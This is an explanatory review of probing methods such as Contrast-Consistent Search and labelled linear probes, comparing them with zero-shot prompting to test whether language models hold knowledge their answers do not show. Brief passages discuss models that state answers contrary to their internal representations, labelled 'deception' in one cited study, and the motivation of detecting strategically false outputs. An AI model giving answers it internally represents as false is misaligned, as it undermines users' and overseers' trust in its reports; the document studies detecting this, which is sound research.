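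CCS also depends on the label split. If most of the correct answers are "Yes", the difference between μ⁺ and μ⁻ includes part of the difference between true and false texts, and subtracting the means removes that part. A forum post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, points out that Burns and colleagues trained only on balanced datasets and shows that imbalance can make the method fail. But when Canavan and colleagues trained CCS on maths solutions, using only correct solutions clearly hurt it, while using only incorrect ones did not.

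The top two rows of the table have the same loss but give opposite answers. CCS sorts questions into two groups without determining which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling of the groups gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so their evaluation used labels for this step.

They also describe a way to avoid this. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. Whichever group the joined statement falls into is the false one, provided the model can handle "and". *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used this kind of logic to make the method fully unsupervised.

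### The 2022 experiment

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, covering film and product reviews, news and encyclopedia topics, inference between sentences, story endings, everyday reasoning and BoolQ. They took 1,000 questions from each dataset (500 from COPA), balanced the labels, trained the probe on 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. They used about nine templates per dataset. They trained each probe from ten random starting points and kept the result with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels.

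For four of the models, the researchers computed the zero-shot baseline in the usual way, by scoring the answer words. The other two, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, are encoder-only models, which don't write continuations. The researchers first fine-tuned both on MNLI, a labelled dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They then calculated the margin as the probability that the answer follows from the text minus the probability that it contradicts the text. The baseline for these two models had therefore benefited from labelled training on a related task, and CCS used the same fine-tuned models.

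The table gives accuracy in percent. The labelled probe, which Burns and colleagues treat as a ceiling, is a logistic regression on the same hidden states. The mean excludes T0, which was trained on most of these datasets.

| Model | Balanced zero-shot | CCS | Difference | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | −2.2 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | +2.2 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | +5.7 | 78.1 |
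| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | +12.7 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | +1.7 | 89.8 |
| *Mean of these five* | 67.2 | 71.2 | +4.0 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | −12.9 | 90.5 |

Without balancing, mean zero-shot accuracy was 62.8%. The standard deviation across templates averaged 6.1 points for balanced zero-shot prompting and 3.2 for CCS. The probe trained with labels was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS, so CCS missed much of what a linear probe could extract from the same vectors, though the labelled probe may also have learned something about the task from its labels.

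### Taking the four-point lead apart

The five differences add up to 20.1 points, and T5 accounts for 12.7 of them, or 63%. Without T5, the average lead is just under two points.

Burns and colleagues calculate that sampling error in their averages is at most 0.8 points, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be sampled. But this figure doesn't include variation between models. If we treat the five models as a sample of language models in general, the differences in the table imply a standard error of about 2.5 points and a 95% interval for the lead of −3 to +11. Five models are too few to establish that CCS usually beats a bias-corrected baseline.

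Results from UnifiedQA, a version of T5 further trained to answer questions, support the view that T5 mainly lacked training in the task. UnifiedQA scores 21.6 points higher than T5 in balanced zero-shot accuracy, 10.6 points higher in CCS accuracy and only 5.2 points higher in labelled-probe accuracy. The further training seems to have improved the output much more than the hidden states.

The two methods also used different parts of T5. Its encoder processes the input and its decoder generates the output. The zero-shot score came from the decoder, while CCS used encoder states for a text that already contained the proposed answer. T5 could therefore have encoded the complete text well even though its decoder had never learned to answer questions in this format.

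GPT-J is the only one of the five models that predicts text from left to right, as current chat models do. The 5.7-point lead on this model is substantial, but both scores are low, and choosing the orientation by test accuracy matters most near 50%. With this choice, a probe that guessed at random on 400 questions would average about 52%. A probe that had found an irrelevant feature could gain more, scoring 58% if its answers matched 42% of the labels.

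The baseline's answers were not flipped in this way, so a template that scored 45% stayed at 45%. To compare the two methods fairly, an experimenter can choose the orientation of both on a separate set of labelled questions, or fix both orientations without labels.

The orientation rule may also explain part of the probes' smaller spread across templates, because it raises every score below 50%. Another reason is that Burns and colleagues trained each probe on all of a dataset's templates together, while the baseline used one template at a time. Pooling the margins from several templates would give the baseline a similar advantage.

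### Whether the probe only copies the output

CCS can provide evidence of hidden knowledge only if it does more than recover the model's output in another form, and Burns and colleagues give several reasons to think it does. In T5 and UnifiedQA, hidden states from the middle of the network worked better than those from the end, which are closer to the output. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. This transfer also makes it unlikely that the probe had only learned which option tends to be correct in a particular dataset.

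CCS also outperformed zero-shot prompting on DeBERTa before the model was fine-tuned on MNLI. The prompts for this test put the sentiment word in the middle: "The following movie review expresses a [label] sentiment", followed by the review. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7%, while a modified zero-shot method that compared the scores for "positive" and "negative" at the last token of the prompt reached 71.6%.

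CCS doesn't need an informative output at that token. But DeBERTa was originally trained to fill in masked words, so it would be more natural to mask the sentiment word and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" there. The 22-point gap therefore shows that the last-token readout was poor, but it doesn't show that asking the model this way would have failed.

### A prefix of wrong answers

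The most direct test of hidden knowledge would be to make a model output false answers and see whether a probe still finds the true ones. Burns and colleagues tried this by putting a list of absurd questions and answers before each prompt. In the list, life expectancy in the United States is 10 years, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and the square root of banana is 42. They expected models to imitate the errors.

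| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with prefix | CCS | CCS with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

The prefix worked roughly as hoped on UnifiedQA, whose balanced zero-shot accuracy fell by 9.5 points while CCS accuracy rose by 1.7. But it did little harm to the other models, and the zero-shot accuracy of RoBERTa and GPT-J even improved.

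A footnote in the study weakens the result for UnifiedQA too. Models behaved similarly when the answers in the prefix were correct, so the false answers probably did not cause the drop in accuracy. Burns and colleagues suggest that the prefix may have been unlike the text the model was trained on.

Burns and colleagues also looked at the most probable output tokens on film reviews. "Positive" and "negative" ranked highest without the prefix, but when it was added, most of the top tokens had nothing to do with sentiment, and many were numbers, like several answers in the prefix. They see this as some evidence that the model imitated the prefix. The result also resembles the readout failures that Guo and colleagues found. A clearer instruction or an answer stem might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but Burns and colleagues didn't test either.

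The accuracy of CCS depended on which part of UnifiedQA the hidden states came from. With encoder states, accuracy held up despite the prefix, but with decoder states it fell to 73.5% from 81.0%, about as much as zero-shot accuracy did. Information about the answer seems to have survived in the encoder and become harder to extract nearer the output. This is the study's best evidence that a model can represent answers it doesn't give, but it comes from one model and one prefix. Burns and colleagues did not test models that produce falsehoods strategically, although concern about such models was part of their motivation for the method.

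### The contrast pairs do most of the work

CCS gets its name and its theoretical appeal from the consistency loss, but a method without that loss is nearly as accurate. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻ and answered each question by the sign of its projection onto that direction. Mean accuracy was 70.1% with PCA and 71.2% with CCS, which are 2.9 and 4.0 points above the baseline.

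This makes sense if the contrast pairs already isolate the answer. The two texts in a pair are nearly identical, and subtracting the means removes the effect of the last word. One of the main remaining differences is then whether the answer is right.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found that CCS and PCA also agree on individual questions more often than expected from their accuracies. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. In every comparison, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Fry et al. (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, trained a probe with a different loss and got weights very similar to those of CCS. They also found tentative evidence that another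 setting of their loss gives higher accuracy than CCS.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7B with each part of the loss removed. The table gives average accuracy over 30 random starting points on three of their datasets:

| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 99% | 98% | 70% |
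| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency loss, which encodes the logic of yes/no questions, contributes little on these datasets. By itself, it can lead to a direction along which the hidden states hardly vary, so that every probability is close to one half and the pairs are trivially consistent. The confidence loss pushes the probe toward high-variance directions, and contrast pairs tend to make the direction that represents the answer one of them.

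Schouten and Bloem therefore propose measuring consistency relative to variance. They look for a direction θ that makes this ratio small:

variance of θ · (φ̃⁺ + φ̃⁻) / variance of θ · φ̃ over all the texts

When the two vectors in a pair are opposite along θ, their sum along θ is zero, and so is the ratio. Standard linear algebra finds the best direction exactly, without random starting points. The resulting probe was about as accurate as CCS wherever CCS was reliable.

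CCS was unreliable on some datasets. On SNLI, another test of inference between sentences, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending only on the starting point. On COPA, the median was 55%, barely above guessing. The strongest direction there tracked whether an option described something pleasant or unpleasant, such as guests being gracious or going hungry. The next strongest direction predicted the correct option 70% of the time, so the hidden states did contain information about the answer.

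### Many features fit the same loss

Farquhar and colleagues argue that this is a general problem. Take any way of assigning 1 or 0 to questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and call it h. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The probe has a perfect loss, yet its answers depend only on the number of letters. A further theorem starts from any probe and changes its answers to any others without changing the loss. Wherever the answer should be different, it replaces both probabilities with one minus their value. (This proof uses a slightly corrected confidence loss, which treats probabilities near zero and near one alike.)

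The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. The outcome of training depends on which features are prominent in the hidden states. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to prompts for three models: T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, and Chinchilla (70 billion parameters). They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

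In one test, each film-review prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. PCA mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts in a contrast pair the same probability, which the consistency loss penalises. To satisfy the loss, the probe must respond to a combination of words, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". The results imply that Chinchilla's hidden states contain such a combination and that it can be more prominent than the sentiment of the review.

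A more realistic version added an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. The instruction-tuned T5 showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs, since they could be detecting only whether the proposed answer matches the word in her opinion.

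In another test, Alice sorted the example texts by topic correctly, except that she always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. PCA was less affected. Ordinary rewording also affected the probes. On TruthfulQA, telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally improved their accuracy, although a probe that had found the model's knowledge shouldn't need that instruction.

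In a separate essay, Burns replies that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could find them all and work out which one is the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model can predict internet text better if it represents what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth.

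A probe that predicts Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer loses accuracy on a labelled test, so such distractions can't explain why CCS beat the zero-shot baseline in 2022. They matter when nobody has labels, because the loss doesn't show that the probe has found the wrong feature. The experiments compared CCS with other probes, not with zero-shot prompting, so they don't show whether Alice's opinion would have swayed the prompted answers too.

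### Negation and new kinds of statement

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and a labelled probe on LLaMA 30B and report that both fail to generalise in basic ways. Their clearest figures are for the labelled probe, which they trained on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. It scored 81–83% on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37–41% when they negated those facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

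The score below 50% suggests that the word "doesn't" had too little effect on the probe's answers. If it had no effect, the answers would be reversed and the probe would score about 18%. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probe had found something that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general.

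They argue that CCS faces a similar problem, since a feature can be consistent without representing the truth. The way Burns and colleagues chose the orientation could also hide a failure like this one. If an experimenter chose the orientation again on the negated statements, a score of 37% would become 63%.

Negation also causes problems when a model simply answers the question, as Hasan and colleagues found with Sonnet 4.6. A probe's failure on negated statements is therefore a reason to prefer the baseline only if the baseline does better on the same statements.

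### Results on newer models

Some of the best figures for recent base models come from Wen and colleagues, who used CCS as a comparison for internal coherence maximization. They report its accuracy at the best layer and in the better orientation, so labels influenced both choices:

| Task | Model | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 70B | 53.0% |

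Internal coherence maximization did better on all three tasks, by 10 to 28 points. CCS appears to lead plain zero-shot prompting by roughly 16 points on GSM8K, but a better prompt removes most of that lead. The gain that Shrivastava and colleagues got from four randomly labelled examples would cut it to about 6 points, before accounting for the use of labels to choose the probe's layer and orientation. On Alpaca, CCS did only slightly better than guessing.

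Canavan and colleagues also ran zero-shot prompts, prompts with examples, CCS and PCA on the same base models. They chose the layer where CCS worked best on GSM8K and the orientation that gave the highest AUROC, so their setup also favoured CCS over zero-shot prompting. But no method was reliable once they made the datasets less convenient.

None of the studies discussed here compares CCS with a bias-corrected zero-shot baseline on a current instruction-tuned model, so it is unknown whether the 2022 gap persists. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied CCS to 16 models with up to nine billion parameters, some of them instruction-tuned. It tested whether CCS separated harmful statements from safe ones, which is a different task from answering questions correctly, and found more stable results after instruction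 tuning. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false or invented content in models' output, includes CCS among its detectors but uses labelled training data to choose the orientation.

The difference between T5 and UnifiedQA suggests that the gap would be smaller for current models, which have had far more training in answering questions. The 2022 datasets may also be too easy to show the remaining gap. On BoolQ, the best current models score about as high as the imperfect labels allow, so a new test would need harder questions with more reliable labels.

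## Comparing the baseline with probes trained on labels

In Burns and colleagues' experiment, probes trained with labels beat the balanced zero-shot baseline by an average of 16.5 points in accuracy, while probes trained without them beat it by 4.0. But labels can improve a probe for reasons unrelated to any hidden knowledge in the model, so the larger lead isn't necessarily stronger evidence of such knowledge.

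### How a labelled probe works

To train a labelled linear probe, the experimenter takes questions with known answers, adds a proposed answer to each, runs the text through the model and records the hidden state h at the last token. Logistic regression then looks for a vector θ and a number b that make

p(correct) = σ(θ · h + b)

high for right answers and low for wrong ones. It minimises the average of

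−log p(correct) for right answers

−log [1 − p(correct)] for wrong answers

A rating of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so the fit avoids confident errors. To answer a yes/no question, the experimenter rates both answers and renormalises:

p(yes) = p(correct | "Yes") / [p(correct | "Yes") + p(correct | "No")]

A mean-difference probe is simpler. Its θ is the average hidden state for right answers minus the average for wrong ones.

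In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked whether probes like these could learn the task from the labels alone. They trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for true and false statements about animals, then repeated the test with random numbers in place of the model's trained weights. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.00 with the trained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random ones. The probes therefore depended on something the model had learned, but this doesn't show that the model would have answered wrongly if asked.

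The zero-shot baseline is itself much like a linear probe. In most models, each logit is the product of the last hidden state and a fixed vector w for that token, so with single-token answer words

margin = [w(Yes) − w(No)] · h

A probe trained on labels can use any direction and threshold, while the baseline, reading the same hidden state, is limited to the direction that the language model's training gave the two answer words and a threshold of zero. The probe is therefore very likely to be more accurate on questions like those it was trained on.

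### What a lead can mean

Some of the probes' lead may come from a better threshold. If the model is biased toward one answer, a probe could beat the uncorrected baseline by copying the model's margins and learning only where to put the threshold. Moving the threshold with Bhatt and Ivanova's correction raised a base model's score on bAbI by nearly 29 points.

A probe can also learn from labels what a dataset counts as correct, which may differ from an ordinary reading of the question. It can pick up accidental patterns too. For example, if the people who wrote the wrong answers tended to make them longer, the probe can learn to reject long answers. A model given only the prompt has no labels to learn these things from.

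### Confidence calibration

A labelled probe usually gives better probabilities too. To measure confidence calibration, an experimenter sorts answers into groups by stated probability and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of the differences:

error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. A low error doesn't require any knowledge, because a method that gives every answer a probability of 50% has an error of zero on a balanced test.

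An experimenter with labels can calibrate the baseline by Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and c:

p(yes) = σ(a × margin + c)

As long as a is positive, it changes the model's confidence without changing any answer. Changing c moves the threshold, which is −c/a, and can change answers. Training a probe with logistic regression makes both adjustments automatically, so comparing the probe's probabilities with a model's unadjusted ones mixes the effect of calibration with the effect of reading hidden states.

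A model can also rate answers itself. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability of "True" as a measure of confidence, known as P(True). In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues reported that larger models' P(True) scores separated right answers from wrong ones. This result is about ranking, and scores that rank answers well can still be too high or too low.

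P(True) is a natural baseline because it prompts the model for the same judgement that a labelled probe is trained to make. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with two labelled probes on simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. With six solved examples in the prompt, P(True) on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96, as did both probes. So on easy statements in a familiar form, probing the hidden states added little to the model's answer.

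### When the probe and the answer disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) looked at individual disagreements between probes and prompted answers. It tested two base models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on BoolQ, CREAK (true and false statements) and SciQ (science questions, reduced to a choice between the right answer and one wrong one). Each experiment used a single template. For each dataset, a logistic regression probe was trained on the last layer's hidden state for the training questions.

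| Dataset | Model | Asked | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ, both models scored about the same as they would have by always answering "Yes", and the probes did hardly any better. These figures are poor evidence for or against hidden knowledge, because neither prompting nor the probes seem to have extracted much.

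With GPT-J on CREAK, the probe beats zero-shot prompting by 20.6 points, but the zero-shot score is no better than guessing. That score comes from one template with no bias correction, and Liu, Casper and colleagues think a better prompt probably exists. Even if GPT-J gave nearly the same answer to every statement, the margins between its yes and no scores might still have separated true statements from false ones. A balanced threshold or an AUROC would have shown whether they did.

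They describe three patterns of disagreement:

| Pattern | Prompted answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | confident and wrong | unsure |
| "Deception" | confident and wrong | confident and right |
| Heterogeneity | more accurate on some questions | more accurate on others |

The word "deception" comes from earlier papers, and Liu, Casper and colleagues don't claim that the models intend to mislead anyone. They found that most disagreements between the prompted answer and the probe fitted confabulation or heterogeneity. On BoolQ and SciQ, the prompted answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset.

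Confabulation can give the probe higher accuracy than zero-shot prompting even if the probe is unsure of its answer wherever the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of questions, and the probe gives its own answer a probability of only 55% on each of them. If the probe is well calibrated, it is right and the model wrong on 11% of all questions, and the reverse is true on 9%, so the probe's accuracy is two percentage points higher.

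The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, whereas GPT-J's prompted answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. Liu, Casper and colleagues attribute much of the probes' success to their better calibration. But making a model less confident doesn't change which answer it rates as more likely, so calibration alone can't explain higher accuracy, and some answers must also have switched between yes and no.

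The researchers combined the methods by taking a weighted average of their probabilities, choosing the weight on 500 labelled questions. The average beat the probe alone in four of six cases. The largest gain was 1.9 points, for GPT-J on SciQ, where the probe alone had beaten prompting by 4.5 points. The prompted answers therefore contained some information that the linear probe had missed, even where the probe was more accurate overall.

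The most useful comparison also used labels to train the model itself. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question and answer pairs, its answers beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Training the model to answer was therefore a better use of labels than training a probe on two of the three datasets. Fine-tuning changes the whole model and may teach it new facts or skills, so these results don't show that the original model could have answered as well with a better prompt.

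### The gap on TruthfulQA

The claim that models contain much more knowledge than their answers show draws heavily on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) reported a gap of 40 percentage points between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of LLaMA-7B's written answers. They turned the benchmark's 817 questions into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, and trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. The best probe classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly.

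The two scores behind this gap measure different abilities. The probe judged supplied answers, and rejecting every one would have scored about 56%, because the benchmark lists more false answers than true ones. LLaMA-7B had to write its own answers. People also recognise many answers they couldn't have produced, so a gap like this doesn't show that the model would misjudge the same answers if asked about them.

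Some details also favour the probe. The 83.3% is the best result among many heads on the data used to rank them. Because the researchers split the pairs at random, answers to the same question could fall on both sides of the split. Training on one false answer about a myth may help a probe classify another as false.

The study's other experiment is better evidence that the direction affects the model's answers. Li, Patel and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected heads toward the "true" side while the model was writing. This raised the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Their main measure also requires answers to be informative, because "I have no comment" counts as a truthful reply. Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced the same year, likewise finds a direction for truthfulness and pushes hidden states along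 it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, made a closer comparison by asking LLaMA-2 7B Chat whether each proposed answer was correct or wrong. The prompts contained solved examples, so this is a few-shot baseline. They trained the probes on TruthfulQA and tested them both there and on eight other datasets:

| Method | TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets |
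|---|---|---|
| Asking | 63.0% | 63.3% |
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Mean-difference probe | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | 79.5% | 56.5% |

On TruthfulQA, the better probe beat the baseline by 19 points, about half the earlier gap, although the model was different too. On the other datasets, it trailed the baseline by nine points. The fine-tuned model also led on TruthfulQA and trailed elsewhere, so the problem isn't specific to reading hidden states. Training on TruthfulQA's labels seems to teach patterns that hold mainly in TruthfulQA.

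More varied training helped. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained new probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, then tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds. The mean-difference probe now led, though by very different amounts:

| Model | Asking | Mean-difference probe | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 64.8% | 70.5% | 5.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B Chat | 72.7% | 73.9% | 1.2 |
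| Mistral 7B, base model | 59.1% | 77.1% | 18.0 |

The probe's lead is largest for Mistral, the base model, which had no training in following instructions. When asked for an answer, Mistral scored exactly 50.0% on COPA and 50.8% on HellaSwag, which suggests that it gave nearly the same answer every time. Scoring the probability of the proposed answer worked better for Mistral, at 64.3%, and cut the probe's lead to 12.8 points. Nobody corrected the threshold for the answers obtained by asking, so some of the remaining lead may be due to answer bias.

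The variety of the training data mattered much more than the amount. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. This makes it more plausible that the probe learned something general, because about 400 examples spread over 41 datasets give it little chance to learn each dataset's quirks.

Fine-tuning LLaMA-2 7B Chat on the same varied data raised its accuracy when asked to 77.7%, seven points above the probe. When the researchers applied the probes they had trained on the original model to the fine-tuned one, the mean-difference probe's accuracy rose from 70.5% to 74.5%. Fine-tuning had therefore made the hidden states easier to separate, as well as improving the output.

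### Hidden factual knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition of hidden knowledge that removes some of these problems. For each question, they collect right and wrong answers and compute

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

K is the fraction of right-wrong answer pairs in which a method scores the right answer higher. With two right answers and five wrong ones there are ten pairs, so a method that orders eight of them correctly has a K of 0.8. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its hidden states has a clearly higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities. A constant lean toward "True" can't create this gap, because both kinds of score are compared on the same answers and K doesn't use a threshold.

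They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model wrote 1,000 answers per question, a second model marked them, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. The labelled probe had a higher K than the probability of the answer, the same probability averaged over tokens, and P(True). Its average relative advantage was 40%, but this ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. (A relative advantage of 40% would be, for instance, a rise from 0.50 to 0.70.)

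On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is evidence that sampling can miss answers a model is able to recognise. But a yes/no question already supplies a candidate answer, so this result is little evidence of what zero-shot prompting would miss.

The definition requires the probe to beat every possible score based on the output, and no experiment can try them all. The probe also had about 2,000 labelled training questions that the output scores didn't use. One of those scores, P(True), may have been weaker than necessary. Gekhman and colleagues define it as the probability of the word "True" alone, which Guo and colleagues found can be nearly uninformative on prompts where comparing it with the probability of "False" works well. The problem may be smaller here, since K compares only answers to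 the same question. The differences are statistically significant, and together they make a better case for hidden knowledge than the TruthfulQA gap does, but they don't show how much of the probe's advantage would remain if the prompted model had the same labels.

### The Trilemma of Truth study

A probe can also do worse than zero-shot prompting. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025, revised 2026) tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements are true, some are false, and some are about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. The correct label for statements about invented things is "neither", because a model can't have learned anything about them.

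For the zero-shot baseline, the models chose from six numbered options. One meant true, one false and two neither, and the last two were there to catch models that weren't following the instructions. The researchers scored every method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for random ones. These are averages of their scores for individual models:

| Method | Cities | Medicines | Words |
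|---|---|---|---|
| Asking, base models | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Asking, chat models | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Mean-difference probe, last token | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Mean-difference probe, all tokens | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The mean-difference probe fell below prompting mainly when the researchers applied it to every token and kept the highest score. It was trained only on the last token, so it often made confident predictions partway through a sentence, before the claim was complete. This is a serious weakness in running text, where the ends of claims aren't marked. In yes/no tests, where the experimenter knows which token to read, the probe beat prompting in 47 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, the strongest prompted model, on the cities dataset, where prompting scored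 0.82 and the probe scored 0.73.

The "neither" statements also put the mean-difference probe at a disadvantage. It was trained only on true and false examples, and could answer "neither" only when a statement's score was unlike the scores of both groups. It often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe was trained on labelled examples of all three classes and learned which tokens to use, so its high scores reflect more supervision as well as a better design.

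Prompted models tended to give one label too often. For example, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct overused "false". The results in the table aren't corrected for this bias, so they probably understate how well prompting could work.

An appendix compares three versions of the instructions. The original uses the words "correct" and "incorrect", the second replaces them with "true" and "false", and the third shuffles the numbers of the options. Some models' scores changed considerably between versions. Shuffling seemed to hurt chat models on the city statements, and Qwen models were particularly sensitive to the phrasing. The main results use only the original version.

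### How the prompt changes what a probe finds

Probes depend on the instructions too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements about the locations of cities or the results of calculations, either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?" They trained a separate probe at each layer.

Probes trained on bare statements often did much worse on the same statements with the question added. Probes trained with and without the question pointed in largely unrelated directions, while probes trained with different wordings of the instruction pointed in similar ones. Adding the question also let probes trained on arithmetic classify simple facts almost perfectly, though they had transferred poorly without it. The tasks that benefited differed between model families.

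An experimenter who applies a probe to a bare statement and compares the result with a prompted answer is therefore comparing the model in two different states. Taking both after the same instruction solves this, but by then the model may have started to compute its reply, so the probe may be detecting the coming answer instead of separate knowledge. Poulis and colleagues leave the comparison with the model's own performance to future work.

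Even with the instruction, probes did poorly on harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on lists of five cities. Performance had already dropped with three cities, when checking two was no longer enough. Probes for a single truth direction seem to work best when the answer is a fact the model can recall.

How well a probe handles negation depends on the layer and the model. Among probes trained on plain statements, those from layers 4 to 10 gave almost exactly reversed verdicts on negated statements, but those from the middle layers got them right. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance, which is a low bar, on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The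 failures on negation that Levinstein and Herrmann found may therefore reflect LLaMA 30B and the layers they used as much as probes in general.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues altered the statements by adding typos, reversing the word order, negating them or translating them into French and Spanish. All three methods did worse as the text became less probable under Llama 3.1 8B. P(True) declined fastest, with a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for a small neural network. But the researchers trained new probes on each altered version, which gave the probes far more training data with typos or French than six examples in a prompt could provide. The steeper decline therefore doesn't show that the output is inherently more fragile than the hidden states.

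### Conditions for a fair comparison

The baseline and the probe should judge the same proposed answers to the same questions. An experimenter shouldn't compare a probe that recognises answers with a model that has to write them, which is the comparison behind the 40-point gap on TruthfulQA. All the answers to one question should also be in the same dataset, either training or test.

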